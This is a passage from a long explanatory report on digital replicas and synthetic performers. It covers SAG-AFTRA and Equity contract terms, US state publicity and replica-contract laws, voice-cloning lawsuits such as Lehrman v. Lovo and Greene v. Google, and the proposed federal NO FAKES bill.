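During a strike, producers may not use a replica if the use requires the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. Otherwise, producers could use replicas of striking actors to break the strike. They may still finish scenes that need no consent, such as those that remain substantially as the actor performed them.

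Studios must also limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent theft and copying. A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for the actor's contractual protections unless the buyer accepts them in writing, including arbitration, and the union approves the buyer's finances. The union has 21 days to respond and can't unreasonably refuse. This seems a sensible answer to Rothman's worry about who might end up owning a person's likeness, because the actor keeps these protections after a sale.

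The protection for children is too narrow. Producers may not use a child's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sex, which is the worst abuse, but parents can still consent to other uses. British agents and actors have been more worried about the uses parents can permit. In June 2026, more than 900 people in the UK signed an open letter against AI clauses in child voice actors' contracts, as Knapp (2026) reported in *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts*.

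A producer must now have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan an actor, but doesn't have to volunteer it when hiring. The rule should discourage studios from scanning everyone in case the scans become useful. Its effect will depend on whether actors feel able to ask for the reason, and on whether an arbitrator would accept something as broad as "flexibility in post-production". Another rule bars producers from using actors' fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except for security systems such as door locks.

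### When may a studio use a synthetic performer?

A synthetic performer can take an actor's job without copying anyone, so rules about consent don't help. In 2023 the studios agreed only to notify the union and bargain over payment, if any, before casting one in a role that would have gone to a human. They also agreed to seek an actor's consent if they named the actor in a prompt to an AI system and the resulting character had that actor's recognisable eyes, nose, mouth or ears. That clause doesn't require consent if a producer gets similar features without naming the actor in the prompt.

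Many people expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax" in 2026, a levy named after Tilly Norwood. A producer using a synthetic performer would have paid what a union actor would have earned into a fund. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider the levy because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

The studios agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They said they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If the union thinks a producer has broken these commitments, it can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned.

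The contract does not define "significant additional value", so the parties could dispute whether saving money counts. A producer might argue that a cheap synthetic actor adds value because the savings paid for better effects. The union would answer that a lower budget does not make the film better. The phrase "to the motion picture" slightly supports the union's reading, but an arbitrator could rule for either side.

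Producers must also show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with a digital replica of a real actor, which is probably the most useful part of the test. The union's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that the two have nearly the same capabilities. If a scene is too dangerous for a human, the union can ask why the producer doesn't use a replica of an actor, who would have to consent and be paid. Few scenes seem to require a synthetic performer, though Crabtree-Ireland gave the example of a story in which the character is itself synthetic.

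He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which would inconvenience a producer who has already booked a studio. But a month is a small part of a large film's schedule, and a producer could plan for it, so the delay will deter last-minute substitutions more than planned ones.

### Permission to train on performances

The agreement gives actors much less control over the use of their performances to train AI. In 2023, the studios promised to meet regularly with the union and discuss payment, if any, for training systems that create synthetic performers. SAG-AFTRA told members that it might return to the subject if the courts and the Copyright Office found that training required consent.

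Under the 2026 agreement, a studio must notify the union when it is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for training a commercial AI system that the public can use. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any payment to actors, but it can't veto the licence, and the studio doesn't have to agree to pay the actors. The studio doesn't have to notify the union if it trains its own model, licenses the material to an affiliate, or gives it away.

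This is the weakest part of the contract, though the studios understandably resisted. A training licence might cover thousands of films, and asking every actor in them for permission could make it impossible to agree. A collective payment would avoid that problem because no single actor could veto the licence, and the union at least learns from the required notice when there is money to ask for.

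### Commercials and video games

In advertising, SAG-AFTRA did get something close to the Tilly Tax in its 2025 commercials contract. The union reached the contract without a strike, according to *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025). An actor whose replica appears in a commercial earns what she would have earned in person, including fees for continued use of the commercial. If a commercial includes a synthetic performer and at least one human in a principal on-camera role, the producer must pay 1.5 session fees (a session fee is the basic payment for a recording or filming session) within 30 days of the first broadcast, according to DLA Piper (2025).

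A synthetic performer therefore costs more than a human's session. But a human also earns use fees for as long as the commercial runs, and these can be worth more than the session fee. According to DLA Piper, a producer who uses a synthetic performer owes pension and health contributions based on the use fees a human would have earned, but apparently not the fees themselves. The synthetic performer could therefore still be cheaper in a long campaign.

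Video games need a different measure because a replica may speak thousands of short lines, some of which few players will ever hear. The 2025 video game agreement bases pay for replica dialogue on the number of lines, counting about ten words as a line. If a replica speaks 6,000 new words, the performer would be paid for about 600 lines. This is easier to verify than a producer's guess about days of filming, since software can count the words.

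Game companies must also describe how they intend to use a replica, and for most future games they can't obtain consent in advance. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, an analysis by the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, covers these rules and the requirement for a usage report within 90 days. The report comes after the replica is used, so it can't prevent an objectionable line, but it gives the actor evidence for a complaint. Potter has no such report for Iona, and the film agreement provides nothing as useful for checking a producer's estimate.

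### The British offer of November 2026

Equity, the UK performers' union, spent much of 2026 negotiating with Pact, the trade body for most British film and television producers. In December 2025, Equity had asked the 7,746 performers who had worked under the existing agreement whether they would refuse digital scans on set to win AI protections, according to Screen Daily. Turnout was 75.1%, and 99.6% of those voting said they would, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). The vote was not binding, but it allowed Equity to threaten credibly that performers would refuse scans.

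After the American agreement, Equity said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries*. On 16 November 2026 it asked nearly 8,000 members to vote on a three-year offer from Pact and recommended that they accept. Under the offer, producers would have to pay for using a replica and get permission for each project, instead of "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026). They would also have to restrict access to replicas, and could not use them during a strike where the use requires the actor's consent. The wording on strikes closely matches the American contract, so Equity seems to have used that deal as its model.

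Most of these details come from The Guardian's reporting, which EconoTimes summarises. Equity's public summary confirms that the offer protects digital likenesses but gives none of the detailed terms.

The offer is a significant retreat because it contains no explicit protection against the use of performances to train AI, as Equity told its members. During the talks, The Canary reported good progress on replicas and synthetic performers but no adequate assurance from Pact on training. In an open letter to Pact, 1,472 signatories, including Tamsin Greig and Nicola Walker, called training "a red line", according to 4RFV, a broadcasting news site. They wrote that they would accept no deal without key protections on it.

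Paul Fleming, Equity's general secretary, nevertheless claimed that the offer had "the best AI provisions in the business" (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). His claim is hard to accept on training, because the American agreement at least requires studios to tell the union about some training licences. The offer would also raise minimum fees by 24% for the biggest films and 9% for television. It would shorten the period of television use covered by the initial fee from 15 years to ten, so actors would receive further payments sooner. A member could reasonably vote for the offer because of these terms, despite regretting its omission on training.

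The ballot closed at noon on 30 November. If members accepted the offer, the agreement will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. British actors depend more on such contracts than American actors do because the UK has no general right to one's image. Campaigners want Parliament to create a personality right.

Equity had already won firmer language in a smaller agreement. Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI* reports that the union's members in Wales approved terms in June 2026 for programmes commissioned by S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster. Producers must get informed consent before they digitally recreate or reuse a performance.

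### What members object to, and whom the contracts leave out

SAG-AFTRA members ratified the American deal with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Under 18% of eligible members therefore voted for it, and only about 1.7% voted against. The low turnout may reflect contentment or indifference as much as doubt.

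A more serious criticism is that the union gave up the right to strike over AI until 2030, which RedShark News' *No more strikes?* calls "the catch". Four years is a long time when the tools change every few months, and commercial video generators barely existed when the actors struck in 2023. The studios asked for the fourth year for stability. SAG-AFTRA replies in *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) that it agreed only after they made the extra year worthwhile for members.

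Crabtree-Ireland also defends the vague language. He told TheWrap that studios are uncertain about AI too, and that the risk of losing before an arbitrator will deter them. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, sees an advantage in letting the two sides work out the rules on real projects, because they could then use those rules to write firmer terms in the next contract. This is plausible if producers bring early cases to the union, but if they wait until synthetic performers are much better and cheaper, the union could have less leverage when the first real test comes.

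None of these contracts cover Potter or the ScotRail employee whose voice replaced hers, and they don't cover most people who appear in online videos or record training materials for companies. Even union actors work under different contracts for different media. For example, SAG-AFTRA members ratified separate television animation agreements in October 2026 (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). The NO FAKES bill would exempt union contracts from some of its limits on licences, which makes sense only for people who have a union to bargain for them.

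### Do replicas take work from actors?

Replicas can clearly replace particular pieces of work. Potter's recordings let ScotRail announce trains in her voice without hiring her or anyone else for new sessions. A human actor would ordinarily have played Norwood's leading role in *Misaligned*. There is much less evidence of how many jobs replicas have eliminated, and these individual cases don't show whether actors as a group are working less.

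The studios claimed that their own use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical in May 2026, which suggests that such performers had taken few or no roles in major productions by then. They had a reason to claim this, since they were resisting a levy, but a leading synthetic role in a studio film would have been hard to hide. A UK government report cited by EconoTimes concluded that authorised replicas can lower producers' costs and earn money for performers, while unauthorised ones can divert work from them. That conclusion doesn't indicate how often either happens.

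The contracts also suggest that displacement is most likely among background actors, the extras who fill out a scene. Under a 2023 protection, a producer may not use replicas of background actors in place of those it must hire on union terms, but the contract caps how many it must hire for each scene. Once it has hired that many, it could fill the rest of a stadium with replicas. The protection also does not cover "tiling", the older technique of copying footage of a small crowd to make a large one, which was already taking some of this work from extras before generative AI.

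Dubbing actors are also likely to lose work to replicas. From July 2027 an American actor can refuse to let a studio make her replica speak German. If she agrees, the German actor who would have dubbed her loses the work and has no say under the American contract. A younger actor who loses a part to a digitally rejuvenated Tom Hanks is in the same position.

Better evidence should be possible, because producers must now pay for replica days as wages and game companies must report how they use replicas. If the unions combined these records and published the totals each year, they could compare replica work with in-person work. The totals would still leave out roles that producers gave to synthetic performers, and small parts that writers dropped because a replica of the lead could do more. To find those, researchers would need to compare cast lists for similar productions before and after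 studios adopted the tools.

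## What do US state laws and courts require?

Americans without a union contract depend mainly on state law when someone copies their voice or face, though Congress may override part of it. The rules vary widely between states, and judges have hardly begun to apply the newest ones. Most rulings so far apply laws that predate AI voices, beginning with a case about a car commercial.

### The Midler rule

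In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court in California considered a Ford commercial in which a backup singer imitated Bette Midler. Ford's advertising agency had approached Midler's agent, who refused. The agency then licensed the song and told the backup singer to sound as much like Midler's record as she could.

Midler won under common law, which judges develop case by case. The court held that sellers commit a wrong if they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Copyright law didn't help her, because anyone may imitate a recording without infringing it. California's publicity statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, didn't help either. It forbids the knowing use of a person's voice to sell things without consent, but the court read "voice" to mean the person's own voice, and the commercial used the backup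 singer's. In 1992 the court applied the common-law rule to a Doritos commercial that imitated Tom Waits, and upheld most of an award of about $2.5 million.

The rule protects stars better than working performers, such as an audiobook narrator whose voice millions of people may have heard without knowing her name. It also doesn't cover accidental resemblance, or a hoaxer who clones a singer's voice to embarrass her, because the hoaxer isn't selling anything.

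Section 3344 is still useful when a company uses someone's real voice or picture. It protects living people whether or not they are famous. They can sue for their actual losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus the company's profits from the use and sometimes punitive damages. The statute exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. The loser pays the winner's legal fees, so suing is a considerable risk for a performer with a doubtful case.

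### Two voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, sued the voice-cloning company Lovo in 2024. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) decided which of their claims could go forward. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true.

The actors, Lehrman and Sage, say anonymous customers hired them through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. One customer, later identified as a Lovo employee, paid Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 and promised to use his recordings only for internal, academic research. The other, whom the actors believe to be Lovo's co-founder, paid Sage $400 in 2019 for what he called test scripts for radio ads. Before delivering the recordings, both actors asked how the customer would use them.

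In July 2023 Lehrman and Sage heard a podcast episode with an AI narrator that sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was selling this voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow", and a clone of Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman". The company told their lawyers that it had permission, that the two voices sold poorly and that it had removed them. The actors say both remained available.

The actors' most important claim was under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. Section 50 forbids anyone to use a living person's name, picture or voice in New York for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets that person, famous or not, sue to stop the use and recover damages. New York has no common-law right of publicity, so if the statute didn't cover clones, the actors could not rely on a rule like the one in Midler.

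Lovo argued that New York's law didn't cover voice clones of living people, because legislators had added a section on digital replicas of dead performers but not of living ones. Judge Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated character can be a "portrait" of a real person, so legislators had no need to mention the living. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait", particularly when software needs only a short recording to make a clone "capable of saying anything, forever". He also found that giving the voices made-up names did not exempt Lovo from the law.

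The claim was nearly too late. New York gives victims one year from first publication to sue, even if they find out later, and Lovo had publicised the voices well over a year before the actors sued. But the year starts again when a company republishes the material, and Oetken accepted that this could apply because Lovo's software kept producing new clips. Someone who finds their cloned voice in a single commercial that ran two years ago might no longer be able to sue.

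Two other state-law claims survived. The actors could sue for breach of contract, since their Fiverr messages might amount to a written agreement even though Lovo's people had used screen names. They could also sue under New York's consumer protection law. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights to the voices, but if the actors had never consented in writing, a subscriber who used the Kyle Snow voice in an advertisement could be liable to Lehrman.

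### Why trademark and copyright law did not fit

Lehrman and Sage also claimed under federal trademark law that Lovo had misled people about the pair's connection with the company. A trademark identifies a product's source. Oetken reasoned that a voice actor's voice is mainly the product itself, and compared it to pictures of the baseball player Babe Ruth in a calendar. An earlier court had held that those pictures showed buyers what was in the calendar, not who had made it.

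Oetken also worried about how a win for the actors on this point would affect other people. Trademark liability doesn't depend on intent, so Lehrman could have sued a newcomer to the industry for naturally sounding like him. Owners can also transfer trademark rights. Oetken cited a case in which the explorer Jacques Cousteau had assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which successfully brought claims against his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her business. Oetken drew on Rothman's work here, and his concern is close to her argument against letting people sell the right to their identity.

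Copyright protected the recordings but not the voices in them. Sage could sue because Lovo had played part of her original recording in a presentation to investors. The actors could not sue over the clones' new speech, because the Copyright Act permits new recordings that imitate the sounds in an old one. Their claim about training failed because the complaint never explained what training is. The judge let them try again and thought the repair might be "straightforward".

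The judge dismissed the fraud claim, partly because New York compensates fraud victims for what they lost, not for what they could have earned. Lovo had paid both actors, so they had trouble showing an out-of-pocket loss. The ruling did not find Lovo liable. The actors still had to prove the facts that the judge had assumed to be true, and their request to represent other voice actors in a class action was still pending.

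### David Greene and the podcast host

A California case raises the harder question of what happens when the person never recorded anything for the company. David Greene (2026), a former National Public Radio host, accuses Google of "deliberate acts of theft" in *Greene v. Google*. Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with AI hosts, and Greene alleges that the default male host has his sound, tone, cadence and mannerisms. Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026) reports that Google called the suit "baseless". *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court* (Vondran, 2026), a lawyer's account of the case, reports that Google maintains the voice is based on a professional actor it hired.

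Google first moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's real complaint was that it had copied his programmes, so federal copyright law displaced his state-law claims. In July, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument and sent the case back to state court (*Greene v. Google LLC*, 2026). He found that Greene's claims were about what NotebookLM produced, and that copying was at most the means of producing it. He reasoned that a recording can contain the whole of one performance but not of a voice. Google also argued that Midler's case was different because a human had done the mimicking. The judge found Greene's claims just like hers, "but with AI rather than a voice actor".

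In October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, as Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. A demurrer is an argument that a claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. Google therefore has to answer the claims, which Greene still has to prove.

Much will depend on how Google made the voice. If it hired an actor with a relaxed public-radio delivery and nobody involved had Greene in mind, Greene should lose under the Midler rule, even if his friends mistake the host for him, because Google didn't deliberately imitate him. If someone played the actor Greene's programmes and asked for a similar delivery, Google would be in roughly Ford's position. Vondran expects the two sides to dispute the actor's instructions, the training data, and whether Google asked testers whom the voice resembled.

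If the state court follows the Midler court's reading of section 3344, Greene must also show that Google used his own voice rather than a very good imitation. Proof that Google trained the model on his recordings would help him. But the more his case depends on those recordings, the easier it is for Google to revive its copyright argument.

Even if Greene wins, the value of the voice won't be easy to determine. People use NotebookLM for many reasons, and Google can argue that few chose it because a host sounded like him. The price of a voice licence may be a better measure than a share of profits.

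### Suits about training

Other plaintiffs object to companies using their voices to build a system, whether or not it imitates them. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta on this ground, and that both companies asked federal judges last summer to dismiss the cases. In Massachusetts, the singer Jason Isbell and other musicians have proposed a class action that accuses the AI music company Suno of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

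The right of publicity is a poor fit for complaints about training AI models on voice recordings. Midler and Greene could each point to a voice that audiences took for theirs. A narrator whose recordings were used to train a speech model, along with those of thousands of others, may be unable to recognize her voice in anything it produces. She may still have a copyright claim, but the publisher often owns the recording.

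Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 might also cover voice cloning. It requires private companies and individuals to get written permission before they collect a person's "voiceprint". Victims can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, without proving that they lost money. Cloning software converts a recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding, which a court could reasonably decide is a voiceprint, although an ordinary recording is not. A developer would reply that it uses the numbers to generate speech, not to identify anybody. If the court rejected that argument, the law would apply even before anyone used the embedding to generate speech.

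### Newer laws on publishing a replica

Since 2024, states have begun to write laws that specifically address AI. *Is This Real?* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, describes a growing set of civil and criminal penalties for AI content that copies a person's identity. Separate laws cover election candidates in states such as New York and New Hampshire, where voters received the call that used a clone of Biden's voice.

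Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects every individual's name, photograph, voice and likeness. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. The act therefore covers imitations, which California's statute did not in Midler's case. It also protects people who are not widely known, although listeners must still be able to tell whose voice it is.

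The act forbids unauthorised use in advertising, as older publicity laws do. It also holds people liable for making someone's voice or likeness available to the public when they know that the person hasn't authorised it. This rule doesn't require a sale, so it could cover a song in a cloned voice that a fan posts for free. The act exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, including news, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. A film may also portray a real person, unless its makers intentionally create the false impression that it is an authentic recording.

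In Tennessee, a court can order the defendant to stop, and can award the person copied their losses and the defendant's profits. That person can sue, and so can a record company that has an exclusive contract with the singer, which is the kind of enforcement help Universal Music Group wanted. But the right is also freely assignable, so the 20-year-old actor offered $10,000 could sell hers permanently. Rothman would forbid such a sale, and the Copyright Office advised against allowing it.

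Illinois amended its Right of Publicity Act in 2024 through HB 4875. The amended act protects individuals against replicas that a reasonable person would take for them, and forbids people to publicly distribute a recording they know contains such a replica without consent. It has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and some documentary or biographical works. The person replicated can recover losses and profits or $1,000, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages for wilful violations. A recording artist's exclusive label can also sue.

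The knowledge requirement in both states protects someone who shares a clip in good faith, but it also makes it easy for a defendant to claim not to have known. A person who discovers a replica should therefore write to whoever is distributing it at once, because a distributor that continues after being notified can hardly make that claim.

More states followed in 2026. A Montana law effective on 1 January creates a property right in the use of names, voices and visual likenesses, according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI and Digital Replicas in Publicity Rights*. Washington added "forged digital likenesses" to its protections on 10 June, according to Blake's *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights* (2026). The word "forged" suggests that Washington is concerned with deception. Because Montana's law is framed in terms of property, a person may be able to enforce it even when nobody is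 fooled.

### Who is liable for the tool?

Tennessee's ELVIS Act also lets people sue whoever supplies the software. It applies to an algorithm, tool or service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. Blake points out that a company could be liable even if it had nothing to do with the recording that caused the harm.

Some companies' tools are primarily for cloning people without permission, but the largest companies' tools probably aren't. A website that offers ready-made clones of 50 pop stars, with no licence from any of them, has little other purpose. ElevenLabs could point to narrators who clone their own voices and publishers who license other people's. The same software can be used for both authorised and unauthorised cloning, so a court would have to decide whether "purpose" depends on the design, the marketing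 or what most customers do. The law would probably cover a model that somebody had fine-tuned on one singer's records, but not a general-purpose model that anyone can download.

In Illinois, a supplier can be liable if it materially contributes to someone else's violation after learning about it. If a singer tells a cloning service which account is producing fake songs in her voice, the service risks liability by leaving the account open, though it probably wasn't liable before she reported it. This test is easier to apply than Tennessee's and fairer to companies with honest customers, but it doesn't help a singer until she has found the account. It also does little about downloaded models, because the developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

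### Contracts that permit replicas

California's AB 2602, Illinois's HB 4762 and New York's law on replica contracts cover people who have signed an agreement. They protect anyone who agrees to perform personal or professional services, so they apply to actors and also to an office worker whose manager wants to use her voice on the telephone line. WashU Law dates the Illinois law to August 2024 and the other two to January 2025.

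These laws make certain contract clauses unenforceable, but none of them bans replicas or sets an amount for damages. If a clause is unenforceable, the company loses the permission it relied on. A performer who wants money would then normally have to show that the company violated her right of publicity or some other right.

Under AB 2602, now section 927 of California's Labor Code, a clause is unenforceable only if it meets all three of these conditions:

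1. It lets the other party create and use a replica of the person's voice or likeness in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It does not include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, the same test that SAG-AFTRA and the studios had adopted.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way that the statute requires.

Illinois and New York use nearly identical conditions. A replica clause fails only if it meets all three, so a company needs to avoid only one of them. A specific description is enough on its own, and legal representation can be too. Commentators often make the conditions sound stricter than they are. Blake, for example, describes AB 2602 as barring boilerplate replica clauses "without clear disclosure and legal representation", which suggests that a company must provide both.

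New York's Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, gives fashion models firmer protection. A model's written consent to a replica must set out the scope, purpose, pay and duration of the use. The model must give this consent separately from the contract with the management company, even if the model has a lawyer.

### Testing one contract

Suppose a California company pays our 20-year-old actor $10,000 to record narration for a day. Her contract lets the company "create a digital replica of the Artist's voice and use it for all purposes, in all media, forever".

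AB 2602 covers the contract because she is performing a service. If the company had bought rights to her voice and cloned it from an old podcast, it could argue that the law didn't apply because she had performed no services. The law also covers only new performances fixed on or after 1 January 2025.

The first condition is that the replica does work that she would otherwise have done in person. This is clearly met if the company uses her clone for the next narration job instead of hiring her again. It is less clear if the company installs the clone in an app that reads out millions of different messages. The company could argue that the clone isn't replacing her work, because no one could have hired her to record all of them. A court might answer that somebody would have had to record at least some of them. The statute does not settle this question, which matters because such software is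 one of the main uses of voice clones.

The clause fails the second condition, a reasonably specific description of the uses, because "all purposes" doesn't describe any particular use. The company can do without a description only if the use is consistent with the contract and with the fundamental character of the original recording. It could probably use the clone to correct a mispronounced name in the narration. It could not plausibly justify a political advertisement this way, even though the contract allows "all purposes", because the advertisement has a different character from the work she recorded.

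The result then depends on who represented her.

| Her representation | Does AB 2602 defeat the clause? |
|---|---|
| No lawyer and no union | Yes, for new performances that replace her work |
| A lawyer who read the contract but didn't negotiate the replica terms | Probably |
| A lawyer who negotiated the replica terms, with the commercial terms stated clearly in a document that she signed or initialled | No |
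| A union for this kind of work whose agreement doesn't mention replicas | Yes |
| A union for this kind of work whose agreement expressly covers replicas | No, but the agreement may set its own limits |

The third row is troubling because the actor followed the usual advice to hire a lawyer, and as a result she is bound by a clause that would have been unenforceable if she had signed alone. Perhaps the lawyer got her a better price, but if the company refused to change the terms on duration or use, AB 2602 gives her no protection for having tried to negotiate them. Rothman's doubts about how much lawyers can do for people with little bargaining power apply here.

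AB 2602 no longer protects the union member, but she is better off because of her union's contract. On a job under SAG-AFTRA's film agreement, the producer would still have to describe each use and get her consent again for another film. The legislators assumed that a union contract would provide the protection the statute doesn't, and for film actors it mostly does.

If the clause fails, the rest of the contract normally stands, so the company can keep the narration she recorded. The statute doesn't specify whether she must pay back any of the $10,000, so a careful company would state separately how much of the fee is for the replica.

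### Do the advertising laws cover replicas?

New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know an advertisement contains. It does not cover replicas, because its definition of a synthetic performer excludes anyone recognisable as a real performer. The law would therefore require a label for an invented woman who recommends a shampoo, but not for a replica of a famous actress.

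This has some logic, because the actress can already refuse under section 50. But if she gives permission, viewers still aren't told that she wasn't filmed for the ad and never tried the shampoo. Many summaries call the law a rule about "AI actors" or "deepfakes", so a reader could easily conclude that it requires labels on both.

The law also exempts audio advertisements, which is a second reason it does not cover voice clones on the radio. It makes further exemptions for using AI only to translate a human performer's speech, and for advertisements for films, games and similar works if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself. An advertiser faces a civil penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is trivial for a national campaign. The law does not expressly let viewers or actors sue.

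California's governor signed a similar law in September 2026 with SAG-AFTRA's support. It requires advertisements shown in the state to disclose "synthetic performers", according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*. Law360 describes these as AI-generated actors, which could include replicas. But the term itself suggests that replicas are excluded, since both New York and the union's film contract use it only for performers whom nobody would recognise. An advertiser who uses a replica in California would still be wise to disclose it, since a short on-screen label costs almost nothing.

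### What state law leaves out

Someone who clones a former partner's voice on a laptop and never plays it to anyone else probably breaks none of the laws on publishing replicas. New York's law covers only use in advertising or trade, and the newer rules in Tennessee and Illinois apply only when the person makes the replica available to the public. Illinois's biometric law might still apply, because it regulates collecting voiceprints. A state that banned private clones would have to police what people do with software at home, though most people would be disturbed to learn that such a clone existed. It seems more practical to act when the owner uses the clone to threaten or deceive someone, at which point older laws on harassment and fraud may apply.

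A larger gap is that some state laws may not cover replicas that make no money. For example, a pupil might clone a teacher's voice, have it make racist remarks and post the clip for free. In New York, the teacher would struggle under section 51 because the pupil isn't advertising or trading, and would probably have to sue for defamation instead. In Tennessee, the teacher could sue for the same harm under the ELVIS Act, and the pupil would have to argue that the clip was satire.

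These laws also offer little protection against a persona replica that has neither a voice nor a face. The writers Grammarly imitated could object that it had used their names, which publicity law has long protected. But if a company trained a chatbot on a columnist's work and sold it under an invented name, the columnist would probably have no publicity claim, because these statutes do not protect a way of writing or thinking.

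A person may also be unable to sue the platform that spreads a replica of her. A federal law, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects websites from most claims over what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property. The federal appeals court that covers California limits this exception to federal intellectual property, so it doesn't help someone with a claim under a state's publicity law. In 2021 the appeals court that covers Pennsylvania decided the opposite, when a newsreader sued Facebook over the use of her photograph. Whether a person can hold a platform responsible may therefore depend on where she sues.

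Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. Minimum damages of $750 or $1,000 would not pay for a day of a lawyer's time, and an unknown person can rarely prove that a clone cost her much more. Lehrman and Sage wanted a class action partly because a company that has cloned hundreds of little-known voices can ignore one actor more easily than all of them suing together.

Defendants in other countries are even harder to reach. In the Lovo case, Oetken found that having subscribers in New York and advertising online without excluding the state was enough, at that stage, to count as using the voices there. On that reasoning, a foreign company that sells clones to New Yorkers has probably used the voices in New York too. But an American court must also have power over the company itself, and if the company has no property in the United States, the winner must ask a foreign court to enforce the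 judgment. That court may refuse, especially if its country has no similar right. If the defendant is an anonymous user with a downloaded model, the victim may not even learn which country to sue in.

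## What would a federal right change, and what do other countries do?

A federal right would give people in every US state the same basic claim against someone who publishes a replica of them. The main proposal is the NO FAKES bill, short for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026, but Congress had not passed it by late November. The committee replaced the whole text before sending the bill to the full Senate, so older summaries don't always match the amended version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

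The bill defines a digital replica much as contracts and other laws do, but requires the imitation to be "highly realistic". The definition also covers a real performance if somebody has materially altered its fundamental character. It doesn't cover cartoons, or chatbots that imitate a writer without using a voice or face, such as Grammarly's. A record label could still remix recordings it owns without asking the singer.

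### A right to license but not to sell

The bill largely follows the Copyright Office's compromise. Everyone, famous or not, would have a property right in replicas of their voice and appearance. They could license this right but not assign it during their lifetime. The committee added that nobody could take the right through bankruptcy, a lien or a court order. Under that rule, Goldman's relatives could not have obtained Simpson's right over replicas of himself, even if they had obtained his other publicity rights. The right would last for up to 70 years after the person's death.

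A licence from a living adult could last no more than ten years. It would have to be in writing, be signed by that person, and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The version introduced in May let an "authorized representative" sign instead, an option Rothman had objected to in the previous bill. The committee removed that option for living adults.

The 20-year-old actor's $10,000 contract lets a company use her cloned voice "for all purposes, in all media, forever". The bill would cut "forever" to ten years, and the original term alone would not invalidate the licence. But the licence would be invalid anyway, because "all purposes" is not a reasonably specific description of the uses. Having a lawyer negotiate the terms would not make it valid, as it would in California.

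A company's next contract would presumably replace "all purposes" with a long list of uses, and a court would have to decide whether the list was specific enough. The bill also sets no limit on renewals, and after a licence ended, a company could keep using the replicas it had already made. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that EFF thinks these safeguards are too weak to protect performers who license their likeness to a studio or label.

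Children would get stronger protection. A child's licence could last five years at most, would end when the child turned 18 and would need a court's approval.

None of these limits would apply to a licence under a union agreement that "addresses digital replicas". This exemption is reasonable for adult actors, because SAG-AFTRA's contract has its own rules on consent, but it is a mistake for child actors. It would also remove the requirement that a court approve a child's licence and the rule that the licence ends at 18. The union's 2026 film agreement has little to replace these protections beyond a ban on nude and sexual scenes, so a child in a union film could end up with less protection than a child in a non-union advertisement. Congress could correct this by applying the exemption only to adults.

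### Publishing a replica, not making one

The Senate bill would prohibit making an unauthorised replica available to the public. Someone who cloned a former partner's voice and kept the file on a laptop would not be liable. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes liability for people who "produce or distribute" a replica, but the bill doesn't list producing one as a prohibited act.

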